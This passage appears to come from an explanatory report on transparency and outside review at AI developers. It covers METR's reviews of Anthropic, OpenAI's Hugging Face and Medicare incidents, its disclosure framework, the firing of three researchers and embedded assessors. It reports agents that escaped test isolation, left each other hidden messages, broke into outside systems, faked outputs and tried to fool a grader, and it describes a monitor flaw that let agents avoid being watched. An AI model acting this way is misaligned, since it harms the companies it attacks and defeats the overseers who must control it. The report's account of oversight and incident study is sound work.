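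An evaluator should leave out claims it cannot defend. It should also hold flattering claims to the same standard as critical ones, and METR did not say that it had. By avoiding comparisons, METR also left out information that a government, customer or potential employee might want, such as which of the four companies monitored its agents least. METR was probably better placed to provide this than anyone else outside the companies.

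### Reviewers who need to be invited back

METR's dependence on access could lead it to soften its conclusions about risk or accept too much secrecy. The evidence is more reassuring about its conclusions. METR told readers that Anthropic's evidence on automated research was inadequate, reported the miscounted survey answer, and found significant problems in the reasoning about Opus 4.6. It agreed with Anthropic's overall rating in all three reviews but explained why, often using evidence that outsiders could check.

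The record on secrecy is harder to interpret. METR did not find any redaction unjustified in October 2025 or March 2026, and the only redacted text it suggested releasing was part of one passage. By contrast, the European Medicines Agency rejected most of the commercial redactions that drug companies proposed in its first year of publication, and the US appeals panel for classified records usually overruled agencies at least in part.

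One explanation is that METR is too lenient because it wants to keep its access. Another is that Anthropic redacted very little and chose its redactions carefully. Drug companies have to submit their clinical reports and lose little by asking for too many redactions. Anthropic, by contrast, wrote its reports voluntarily and decided what went into them, so it could leave out a sensitive fact instead of having to justify a redaction. The redactions in such a report will tend to look reasonable even if the company is withholding a great deal. Two reviews of one developer cannot show which explanation is right, and both could be partly true.

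The reviews have also helped Anthropic find problems itself, a benefit that doesn't depend on how tough the reviewer is. Anthropic discovered the possible pressure on its models' chains of thought because METR asked a detailed question. In August 2026, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic noticed a set that its earlier search for security incidents had missed. The set contained a fourth incident, involving an early version of Opus 4.6.

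This kind of benefit depends on the company wanting to find its own mistakes. METR had to accept many of Anthropic's statements without independent proof, and one employee interview would not have exposed a determined deception. A company that wanted to deceive reviewers could also decline to take part, since such reviews are voluntary.

### The August 2026 report

Anthropic published its next risk report on August 14, 2026. The Next Web and the blogger thezvi both noted that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the report but had not. Thezvi thought the Trust should at least request one next time.

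An outside review for METR by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes covers the August report's section on "Misalignment in high-stakes settings", a subject that Anthropic's February policy had called sabotage. That review would not extend to the section on biological weapons, which covers the missing filters on the contractor platforms.

The incident that Anthropic redacted completely shows how little the compulsory review rule covers. The reviewing Claude model found the incident informative, so an outside safety researcher might well have called it important. But the report would count as significantly redacted only if omitting the incident stopped readers from meaningfully assessing Anthropic's conclusions. Even then, the rule would not apply, because Anthropic did not consider any of its models highly capable.

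The four criteria would have been more useful here than the trigger. Redacting a whole incident is broad, and the model's assessment suggests that the redaction was material. A reviewer would probably have asked whether a summary could protect the sensitive details. METR recommended summaries for the two material redactions in 2025, and the Claude model similarly argued for an abstracted version of this incident. According to The Next Web, Anthropic called the model's three criticisms fair, including the third, which concerned the redacted incident, and said that with more time it would have been worthwhile to address the first two in more detail.

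## Incident disclosure at OpenAI, summer and autumn 2026

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, 2026, before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible, so OpenAI could not withhold the whole incident. Anthropic could black out a whole incident in its August 2026 report because readers apparently had no other way to learn about it.

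The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into software through a specified weakness. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it meant to keep the agents isolated from each other and from the internet. Some tasks were impossible. Agents looking for a way to cheat began leaving each other messages in Artifactory, the service that supplied their software packages, and exploited flaws in it to get online. According to an OpenAI technical report, between July 11 and 13 they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four of its private code repositories.

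OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 only as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. On July 19, a monitoring alert led OpenAI staff to the agents. OpenAI told Hugging Face on July 20 and the public on July 21.

### What the investigators could ask

On July 29 OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation by two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the investigation's terms and findings.

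The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. These six closely resembled questions in a general plan for such inquiries that METR had already published. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the nature of the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. It was a fair question, and its answer was the most likely of the seven to shift some blame away from the company.

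The agreement left out other questions from METR's plan. The investigators did not examine whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs were also out of scope.

OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from June 26 to July 13. It explained that an agent first gained administrator access to Artifactory on the first date, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on the second. The dates make sense for a study of that attack, but they prevented the investigators from studying two other episodes. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and after July 13 they broke into more of OpenAI's own systems.

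They worked on OpenAI's premises for six days. The plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and could request data but not search the company's systems themselves. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

They also had no access to the main model involved, an unreleased research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't use it either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it. This fits the company's technical report, which dates the lockdown of the model's weights to July 23, before the inquiry began. Locking away a model that has just attacked another company is a good safety measure, but it meant that nobody outside OpenAI could test explanations of the model's behaviour by experimenting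 on it.

### Thirty quotations

OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information from the public report except the broad scope and terms of the inquiry. Nearly everything about the agents' behaviour was nonpublic, so the company could remove almost any fact about it, but not the investigators' opinions.

The clearest example is OpenAI's limit on quoting the agents' chains of thought. The investigators read about 1,300 transcripts that included the raw reasoning, and they quoted more than 100 passages of it in a private report to OpenAI. OpenAI, citing intellectual property, limited the public version to thirty passages. The investigators paraphrased some of the others in curly brackets, with angle brackets where they were unsure what the agent had meant.

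The difference matters because one of the seven questions was how the agents reasoned. When an agent discovers the message board and writes "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", readers can judge the tone for themselves. In one paraphrased passage, the investigators replaced the agent's reaction to a successful trick with "[Excitement]", so readers have to trust their description, which is probably accurate.

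The risk of distillation is a good reason to keep most raw reasoning private, but a hundred short passages would be of little use for distillation. Even a short passage might reveal something about how OpenAI trained the model, but that would justify removing that particular passage, not stopping at thirty quotations.

The investigators marked several other redactions. OpenAI removed figures about the length of the transcripts. It also removed part of the name that the agent coordinating much of the cheating had given itself, so the name appears publicly as "PHASEONE[big]". The reason given for both redactions was again intellectual property.

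A more important redaction removed some context about how OpenAI had trained and used the main model. One researcher had noted that agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why so many of them followed instructions from strangers on a message board. OpenAI confirms in its report that it trained the model for persistence and collaboration. More detail about that training would help people work out whether other developers' models might behave the same way, so the public has a strong need to know it, but OpenAI also has a strong case for treating it as a trade secret.

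### What the redaction statement certifies

In a "redaction summary statement" at the top of the report, the investigators certify that, beyond what they note in the text, OpenAI removed "no additional information that was important to our conclusions".

The investigators tried to agree with OpenAI on wording to describe each redaction. If they had failed to agree on an important one, they would have changed the statement, and readers would have known that something was missing even if they couldn't tell what. This arrangement is useful because it gives a company that wants to avoid such a change a reason to accept an honest description of what it removes.

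The statement leaves room for unmarked redactions that the investigators considered unimportant, as METR's report on four companies did in May. Redactions also counted as material only if they mattered to the investigators' answers to seven questions. A security specialist who wanted to know why OpenAI's defences failed might have needed a deleted sentence that the investigators did not.

OpenAI also gave feedback that went beyond redactions, and the investigators edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. Such edits can change what readers take from a document without removing any facts, and the statement does not cover them.

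The statement also could not cover records that OpenAI never handed over. The investigators had a better way to check for these, because they had a copy of the message board as well as the transcripts. They picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. They estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. If OpenAI had held back the worst transcripts, the investigators would have found many messages written by agents that were not in the transcripts.

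This comes close to solving the problem of omission described in the first section, because one set of records served as a check on the other. Both sets came from OpenAI, however, and it copied the message board on July 20, after agents had gained enough control to alter it. The investigators thought an important alteration was unlikely but could not rule it out. They also estimated that at least 7% of the transcripts contained commands or outputs that the agents had faked, mostly as small experiments.

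### How short was the leash?

A critic could fairly object that OpenAI gave the investigators too little independence. The company under investigation chose the period, supplied the evidence and could cut the results. The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other OpenAI model involved in the attack, to read them. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they couldn't be sure that it had never misled them.

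The most serious objection concerns what OpenAI's staff knew. A security tool raised an alert on June 27. Responders traced the activity to agents using Artifactory as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 5 responders found that someone or something had taken over Artifactory with administrator rights. OpenAI rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed on July 7. These events fell within the dates OpenAI had set, but the agreed questions were about the agents' conduct, so the investigators did not assess the conduct of the people supervising them.

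In reply, the investigators point to how far their access widened. They began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they wrote that this sample was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them nearly 1,200 selected by a broader search. It also raised their text-processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. The investigators called the exercise "an excellent precedent" for investigating such incidents.

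Few companies have let outsiders read raw records of a serious failure while still investigating it themselves. But the wider access addresses only the complaint about data, not the one about scope. OpenAI could also have declined each request, and the next company to face such an inquiry can cite these terms as the accepted standard.

The investigators wrote that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but readers can't tell which sentences would otherwise have been different.

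### OpenAI's own account

OpenAI published its technical report on the same day, August 26. The investigators had not seen it beforehand, and their job did not include checking its claims. It covers a longer period than the investigators' report and is the source of most of the facts that embarrass the company, including the June 27 alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* also cites it for the fact that an internal team had noticed the message board and forbidden internet access a month before that alert. OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

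Disclosing the alert counts in OpenAI's favour, since a company intent on hiding its mistakes would have left it out. But the public has only OpenAI's explanation of why nobody acted on it. The security firm CrowdStrike helped validate key findings, but OpenAI's outside lawyers had retained such experts to assist them, which often lets a company keep the underlying work confidential.

The two reports differ in emphasis on the agents' motive. OpenAI's introduction describes the attack as a by-product of models trying to solve the test. Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the answers. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it into accepting those answers. That motive is more worrying, and establishing it required access to the raw reasoning.

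The journalist Forlini (2026) also pointed out, in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, that OpenAI did not publish the prompt it had given the agents. Its report contained no code and none of the agents' messages that its staff had shown at the Black Hat security conference three weeks earlier. Hugging Face's account, published in July, was a few pages shorter but included specific lines of code and evidence from its systems.

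Some of these omissions are hard to justify. OpenAI had already made the Black Hat messages public, so leaving them out was probably an editorial choice. Code could help an attacker if the flaw it exploits is still open, which is a good reason to delay publishing it but not to withhold it permanently. Omitting the prompt is harder to excuse, because readers need it to judge whether the agents disobeyed their instructions. The outside investigators partly filled this gap by reporting that the instructions limited agents to the specified weakness. OpenAI did not respond to Forlini's question about the prompt.

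In one visible omission, OpenAI called a company "Organization 1" instead of naming it. The agents had used a customer's leaked password to store files on the company's platform. The reason for withholding the name is fairly easy to guess, since OpenAI found no damage to the company beyond the use of that one account.

### Twenty-nine days before an email

While investigating the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI searched its records for similar cases and found one in Australia. An agent researching medical spending had broken into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The portal held aggregated data and no patient records, but the agent had read nonpublic files.

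Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from emails and text messages that the government later gave to parliament. The agent broke in early on June 19, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12. On September 10 it emailed an address where members of the public report security flaws. Services Australia did not notice the email for almost 36 hours.

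Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on September 24. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that he was deeply disappointed by the delay and objected to how OpenAI had given notice.

OpenAI's failure in the 54 days before August 12 was one of detection. It couldn't disclose what it didn't know, so no ground for withholding applies to this period. But OpenAI does choose what to monitor, and before July it had concentrated its chain-of-thought monitoring on internal coding and paid less attention to research. OpenAI estimates that the system it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

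For the next 29 days, OpenAI knew about the breach and the Australian government did not. IT Pro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes the company's explanation that it had been "validating and investigating the facts". That does not match any of the usual grounds for withholding information. Trade secrecy could not justify hiding the break-in from the agency that had suffered it, and security was a reason to disclose it, because the agency couldn't fix a flaw it had not heard about.

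OpenAI was reviewing billions of agent runs, and a false alarm to a foreign government would have been embarrassing. But once Services Australia opened the email, it took only four days, including a weekend, to confirm the flaw. OpenAI had also acted much faster in July, when it told the developer of Artifactory about a flaw one day after discovering the damage and contacted Hugging Face on the day it found the stolen credentials, before it understood what had happened.

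OpenAI has since stopped defending the delay. It apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and wrote that it should have handled its response better. Its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on October 6 that the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information". According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), he promised to notify affected parties immediately and said OpenAI would support mandatory breach reporting.

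The public waited another two weeks after the email to learn of the breach, and the government was responsible for most of that delay. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Officials also worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready. Security could justify some of the delay, since the agency was still repairing the portal, but governments also like to control the timing of bad news.

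### Nineteen published cases

Outsiders also forced OpenAI to explain how it decides what to publish. In early September, researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on the German-language wiki that OpenAI's agents had hijacked, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The company wrote that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents, as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*.

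On September 16, OpenAI published its disclosure standards and six cases in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee can flag a possible incident, and senior safety and alignment staff then decide whether to investigate and whether to publish. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents*, OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12, while complex cases have no fixed timetable.

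By October 16, OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 cases. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most had happened in May or June and that OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. The table compares some of the cases with the two attacks described above.

| Incident | Happened | OpenAI noticed | OpenAI disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent used an exposed access key without permission | By May 25 | May 25 | September 16, to the public |
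| Medicare portal | June 19 | By August 12 | September 10, to the agency |
| Agent paid with a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet | June 26 | September | Mid-October, to the public |
| Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 19–20 | July 20 to Hugging Face, July 21 to the public |
| AI grader tried to upload fraudulent reports | October 6 | By October 16 | By October 16, to the public |

OpenAI took longest to publish the access key case after learning of it. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists May 25 as the discovery date, 114 days before publication. The agent had been looking up earnings figures for a Californian county and made some up when it couldn't find them. If the new deadlines had applied from the day of discovery, even a case needing a minor investigation would have appeared by mid-June.

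OpenAI could have justified withholding the key itself on security grounds until its owner cancelled it, but cancelling a key usually takes minutes. The newspaper reports that OpenAI originally planned to publish cases less often, in batches. No one lists this kind of convenience as a ground for secrecy. The October case shows that OpenAI can publish within ten days when it notices a problem quickly.

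The new deadlines are weakest for the incidents in which outsiders have most at stake. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face attack would have gone on the track for large investigations, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). That track, meant for complex cases and particularly those involving third parties, is the only one without a timetable. In July, before it had a framework, OpenAI told the public two days after the alert. Kwon's promise of immediate notice helps the victims of such incidents but doesn't limit how long everyone else may have to wait.

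Outsiders also can't tell how many cases OpenAI has left unpublished. The company has warned that the published cases do not show how often its models misbehave, and Playtech's *OpenAI publică noi incidente cu AI care a încercat să ocolească regulile* reported that the list does not include every case under investigation. OpenAI plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers and regulators, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. For now, its own staff decide which cases to publish, and outsiders have no right to see the ones they reject.

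In one of the October cases, which OpenAI rated critical, an agent got around the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. OpenAI did not name the website. If the flaw is still open, naming the site could invite further attacks, which would be a good reason to wait for a fix. OpenAI gave no date for releasing the name and did not immediately answer when Forlini asked which government was involved.

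## The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers, October 2026

OpenAI fired three safety researchers on October 1, 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's main technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, and another, Mikita Balesni, had also worked on that investigation. The third, Jasmine Wang, had signed a public letter calling for slower AI development. OpenAI accused them of mishandling sensitive information, but it has not publicly disclosed what the information was or published the policy that protects it.

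### From a news story to three dismissals

The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account of what led to the dismissals. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper arguing that developers should preserve their ability to monitor chains of thought. Wang was a co-author. In the summer of 2026, employees of several AI companies discussed new designs that would let models reason for longer while writing down fewer of the steps.

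Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher on the Hugging Face inquiry, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal OpenAI channel that included the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. Balesni said that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt, and that he had removed company secrets before sharing it.

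On September 1 the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the reporting "confused". At about the same time, he acknowledged that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, according to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*.

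OpenAI began a leak investigation within weeks. Its security staff called in several employees, including these three, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had set their chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to delete messages automatically. A week later OpenAI summoned the three to separate 2 p.m. meetings and fired them.

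The design of a leading model is among the clearest trade secrets a developer can have. This one was also relevant to safety, because a design that hides a model's reasoning weakens one of the best ways to catch misbehaviour. It is hard to argue in detail against adopting such a design without describing it.

### What each side claims

On October 8 the three researchers published a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees. OpenAI replied the next day in a note, which *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* (Financial Express) reproduces. The table also draws on the researchers' posts, as quoted in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026), both sides' statements to The Wall Street Journal, and an OpenAI statement published by KJZZ.

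| Point | OpenAI | The researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Reason given | More than one violation of "clear policies" on sensitive information, and a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter describes | Korbak: how he communicated with METR. Balesni: speaking too much to outside safety groups. Wang: accessing an executive's email |
| Details | The company generally keeps employment matters private | OpenAI never explained in writing what they had mishandled |
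| Secrets | They mishandled sensitive information | They never shared confidential information with anyone outside |
| Signal | OpenAI had not approved it, but its use was not the sole reason | Disappearing messages are a basic security practice |
| Motive | OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns | The stated reasons were a pretext |

Some of these claims are compatible. A policy on handling information can cover the channel as well as the content, so Korbak could have broken it by discussing permitted subjects with Greenblatt on Signal, without revealing any secrets. He told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had objected to his use of "unsanctioned channels", which fits this reading. Korbak also says that talking to METR was his job, which is a good answer if OpenAI objected to the conversations themselves, but not if it objected to his use of Signal.

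It is less clear why OpenAI dismissed Wang. She says she had once needed the executive's inbox for work and had asked OpenAI nearly a year earlier to remove her access. In September she opened a sensitive email by mistake, reported it immediately and told nobody what it said. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, but OpenAI has not said whether it objected to something Wang did with the email or to something else.

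The public record doesn't show whether any of the three revealed confidential information. Deleted messages can't show whether their senders leaked anything, so a company investigating a leak has a fair reason to object to the deletion. Balesni said OpenAI's investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies giving The Information anything confidential. Outsiders also can't check whether the further breach of trust happened, or whether OpenAI ever told the three what it was.

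The best evidence about motive would be how OpenAI treated other employees who did the same things. If many of them used disappearing messages with outside researchers and kept their jobs, the charge of pretext would look much stronger. Only OpenAI has that information. Before the investigation, Korbak had argued internally that METR would get too little access, while Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders away from OpenAI's intellectual property. This disagreement could have given managers a reason to want Korbak gone, or to worry about leaks.

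Balesni has since raised a third possibility. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes him as partly wishing the cause was just a badly run investigation, paranoia and lack of sleep after a difficult summer.

### A rule that outsiders cannot read

OpenAI says its policies on sensitive information are clear. In their letter, as quoted by thezvi, the researchers asked the company to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". The policies may be clear about documents and passwords but vague about conversations with auditors.

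The phrase "sensitive information" is also broader than the terms the researchers used in their denials. Balesni wrote that he had never shared the company's intellectual property, but an internal forecast, a disagreement between managers or the name of an outside partner might be sensitive without being intellectual property. So OpenAI could be right that he broke the rule even if his denial is true.

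Suppose an assessor asks an OpenAI engineer over lunch whether the company's monitors cover all its agents. The engineer knows of a gap and is 95% sure that mentioning it is allowed. The engineer could be fired for guessing wrong but risks nothing by staying silent. Any harm from silence would fall on people who later rely on the assessor's report. A sensible engineer will therefore keep quiet about many things that the policy allows employees to disclose.

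The dismissals would make other employees more cautious even if OpenAI had good reasons to fire all three. Colleagues who don't know what the three did can't tell whether they have done something similar, so anyone who has messaged an outside researcher has some reason to worry. Employees could easily become cautious about making reports that whistleblower law protects, too, because they would have to describe the same kind of information.

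Korbak said former colleagues had told the researchers they were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. This is second-hand evidence from someone with a stake in the dispute. Better evidence will be hard to get, because people who are afraid to speak are unlikely to say so on the record.

There is a good case for OpenAI's silence. It had a valuable design to protect, and The Free Press Journal reports that police had arrested a man weeks earlier for allegedly bugging sensitive meetings at OpenAI. An employer investigating a leak would be careless to ignore deleted messages and the use of unapproved channels. The employer may also be unable to explain a dismissal without exposing the secret involved, harming a former employee's reputation or weakening its position in a lawsuit. Thezvi, who is mostly critical of OpenAI here, accepts that the company could have legal,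 ethical and practical reasons to say little.

These reasons justify withholding the details of three personnel cases from the public. They are much weaker grounds for withholding them from the researchers themselves, who could have received a written explanation in confidence. Balesni publicly invited OpenAI to send one. The reasons also don't justify keeping the general rule secret, because OpenAI could publish what staff may tell an outside assessor without mentioning anyone it has fired.

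Anthropic published part of such a rule in October, when it announced that METR staff would get "employee-like access" to its offices, hardware and internal tools. The Wall Street Journal reports that Anthropic told employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, including model architectures, which Anthropic considers especially likely to leak. This large exception would cover the design at the centre of OpenAI's leak investigation, but Anthropic employees would still know that the default is to answer METR's questions.

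### METR's six levels

METR holds secrets belonging to several competing developers and has published an outline of how its staff must treat them. It sorts information into six confidentiality levels, ranging from public to siloed within the organisation. The level appears as a prefix on internal channels and documents, so staff don't have to remember it. Information about unreleased models is at the most restricted end, available only to researchers working directly on the model. They refer to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows who made it.

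The policy gives staff standard answers to sensitive questions, and new employees practise them in mock interrogations. It also warns about easy mistakes, such as letting a calendar entry show on the screen outside a meeting room, or telling someone that METR does *not* have access to a model. A listener can work out from such denials which models METR does have access to. METR encourages staff to flag possible lapses, keeps a log of slips and near misses, and reviews what went wrong.

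A log like this works only if people can report their own mistakes without expecting to lose their jobs. OpenAI says it is "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith. Wang says she reported hers and was fired over it. Both statements could be true if OpenAI had found something worse, but an employee deciding whether to report a mistake has only these two statements to judge by.

METR's rules are clear but strict. Staff may comment on AI companies only on the basis of public information, and outside official communications they should avoid blanket statements, such as that no laboratory is close to a certain ability. The public might want exactly that kind of statement from METR. METR also has a strong incentive to be strict because it depends on the companies for access. It published only excerpts of the policy, and the outline does not explain how it punishes serious breaches.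 OpenAI may have equally detailed internal rules, but outsiders can read enough of METR's to see roughly what its employees may say.

### Outside assessors at OpenAI

The letter's first demand was that OpenAI give outside evaluators the "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised on September 12, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. OpenAI replied that it remained committed to embedding assessors and was finalising contracts.

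OpenAI had already tried outside review on a small scale. From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported in October that the researchers found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The evaluators had no independent right to reveal what it had removed. These terms were weaker than those of the Hugging Face inquiry, where the investigators could at least certify that no important redaction was hidden.

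On November 16 the company named four assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms:

- Apollo Research will place six people inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards.
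- Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. The limit on redacting unfavourable findings is similar to the classification order's ban on secrecy to prevent embarrassment, but Apollo cannot overrule OpenAI.

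The terms on talking to staff bear most directly on the dismissals. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule has a sensible basis, since one engineer's remark may be wrong or out of date. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so, which is valuable because it lets readers know that information is missing.

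But Apollo must also involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance, as Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports. Such an employee now has a clear procedure, which is part of what the letter asked for, but OpenAI also learns who wants to talk. After the October dismissals, an employee with an awkward fact to report might reasonably prefer to say nothing.

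Critics said the programme fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams, and noted that the company can withhold information from Apollo because of security risks, intellectual property or "technical infeasibility". Korbak concluded that OpenAI wanted to retreat quietly from an "awkward overpromise". Balesni said that in his last week at the company, assessors were still negotiating for small improvements in access that Altman's pledge should already have given them.

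OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Having four outside groups work on unreleased models is real progress that no law required. Even so, thezvi observed that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, the task best suited to an assessor with an employee's access.

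### California's allegations about staff

California sued OpenAI on the day the company announced its assessors. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state accuses OpenAI, among other things, of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general.

The state also complains that OpenAI withheld information from its investigators. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI did tell the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by mid-October, though the two counts may use different definitions.

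If the lawsuit proceeds, the state could ask the court to order OpenAI to hand over its policy on sensitive information and its records of the three dismissals. A judge could then compare the policy with what the researchers did, even if the public never sees the policy or the records.

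## Hazardous findings and government requests for secrecy, 2025 to December 2026

Publishing some safety information would endanger people who have nothing to do with the developer. A working recipe for a pathogen, or an unfixed flaw in software that millions of websites run, helps an attacker whoever publishes it. This is the strongest reason for withholding information, and few of the AI companies' critics dispute it. They disagree about how much has to stay secret and for how long, which depends largely on whether the danger can be fixed. Programmers can often fix a software flaw within weeks, but replacing the encryption that protects the internet takes years, and a recipe for a weapon stays useful to an attacker almost indefinitely.

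### Test reports on biological weapons

AI developers publish the results of their weapons tests in model reports, also called system cards. Many of these tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with answers graded by a person or another model. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) complained in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that the reports often lack basic facts about method. A developer may report that its model beat the average human without saying how expert the humans were. It may test the model only with safeguards on, which understates how dangerous the model would be if someone got around them. For its o3 model, OpenAI converted a published multiple-choice test on laboratory protocols to open-ended questions. This made the test harder and more realistic, but outsiders can't interpret the score unless they know exactly what changed.

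An attacker could do almost nothing with these missing facts, so McCaslin and colleagues ask for all of them in STREAM, the reporting standard they proposed after consulting 23 experts. Its 28 criteria include the number of questions, the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the uncertainty in the score and how well human experts did. A report earns one point, half a point or nothing on each.

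One criterion concerns the score that would have worried the developer. In an invented example, a developer records in advance that a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, would be strong evidence that its model can't troubleshoot laboratory work like an expert. A higher score would call for more tests. Readers can then interpret a score of 58% as strong evidence that the model lacks this ability, without the developer revealing anything that would help an attacker make a weapon.

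Sample questions are harder to publish safely. STREAM requires at least one question and answer from each test but lets the developer black out most of the content. In its example, the question asks for a protocol to enhance a pathogen, with the names of the pathogen and the trait blacked out. In the answer, a note replaces four steps and gives their length as about 600 words. Readers can still see that the test requires a detailed laboratory procedure and that the question is in the 54th percentile for difficulty.

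If a developer thinks that even this much would be dangerous, it can leave the information out without losing points. It must confirm in the report that it gave the details to an independent party, such as a government testing institute, and that party must provide a statement about them.

STREAM's exemption is wider than the hazard that justifies it, because it covers anything that would reveal proprietary methods as well as information that developers believe could harm national security. STREAM sets no date for reconsidering an omission. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that STREAM measures only the quality of reporting, so a developer could score well by fully describing a bad test.

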